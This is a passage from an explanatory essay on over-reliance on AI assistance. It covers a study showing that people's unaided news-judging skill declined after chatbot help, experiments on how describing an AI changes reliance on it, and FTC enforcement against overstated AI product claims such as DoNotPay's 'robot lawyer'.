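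Regular help from an AI might also weaken the skills people need to catch its mistakes. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons) describes an MIT Media Lab study in which 67 people judged pairs of news headlines and images over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. But by the fourth week, their accuracy without it on new items was 15 percentage points lower than at the start, and about a quarter of them thought they were improving.

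Boredom or harder news items could also produce a fall like this, and only a comparison group that never used the chatbot could rule them out. The study was also small, with about 50 news items. Still, the result is a reason for caution about remedies tested in only a single session, because a chatbot that makes people more accurate at first could leave them less able to notice its errors a month later.

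People also did better alone later if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions than if it had simply told them the answer, though the questions slowed them down at the time. Like answering first, guiding questions make the person do some of the reasoning. They are more useful for someone who wants to learn to spot false news than for someone who needs to know tonight whether two medicines are safe together.

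### Correcting the claims

Companies could also describe their systems more modestly, but there is little evidence that this would change how people use the answers. The video by Chen and colleagues that presented LLMs as machines made people slightly more careful when a reply contradicted itself, but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI overall. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, experts who had read that their AI would give advice only when it could help took that advice about as often as the other experts did, until the first time it gave none. The groups were small, but the experts' experience with the AI seems to have mattered more than the description they had read.

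*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports a larger effect from how an AI is described, at least on how much people use it when they write. But people may drop good suggestions along with bad ones, so using the AI less isn't necessarily better. None of these studies corrected a claim that AI is smarter than people and then counted how many right and wrong answers people followed.

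Regulators have acted on exaggerated claims because misleading customers is illegal whether or not it changes how they use the product. In the United States, a company must have a reasonable basis for factual claims before advertising them. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, announced a case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". DoNotPay had told customers they could use the service to sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time.

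The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers. The company settled without admitting the allegations. It agreed to pay $193,000, to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal services, and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC made the order final in February 2025. Such orders normally last 20 years, but the FTC can end them early. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

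The DoNotPay order allows the company to say that its AI matches a lawyer only if it has proof, so the claim could become lawful if the product improved. The FTC took a similar approach in 2025 to Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text.

Claims like these are easy to test because they concern a product on sale and a task with a known standard. A chief executive's prediction that AI will soon be smarter than everyone, or a newspaper's enthusiasm, is much harder to challenge this way. The rule also permits true claims. If a company truthfully advertises that its model has proved a famous theorem, a reader may still wrongly conclude that the model is just as good at tax law.
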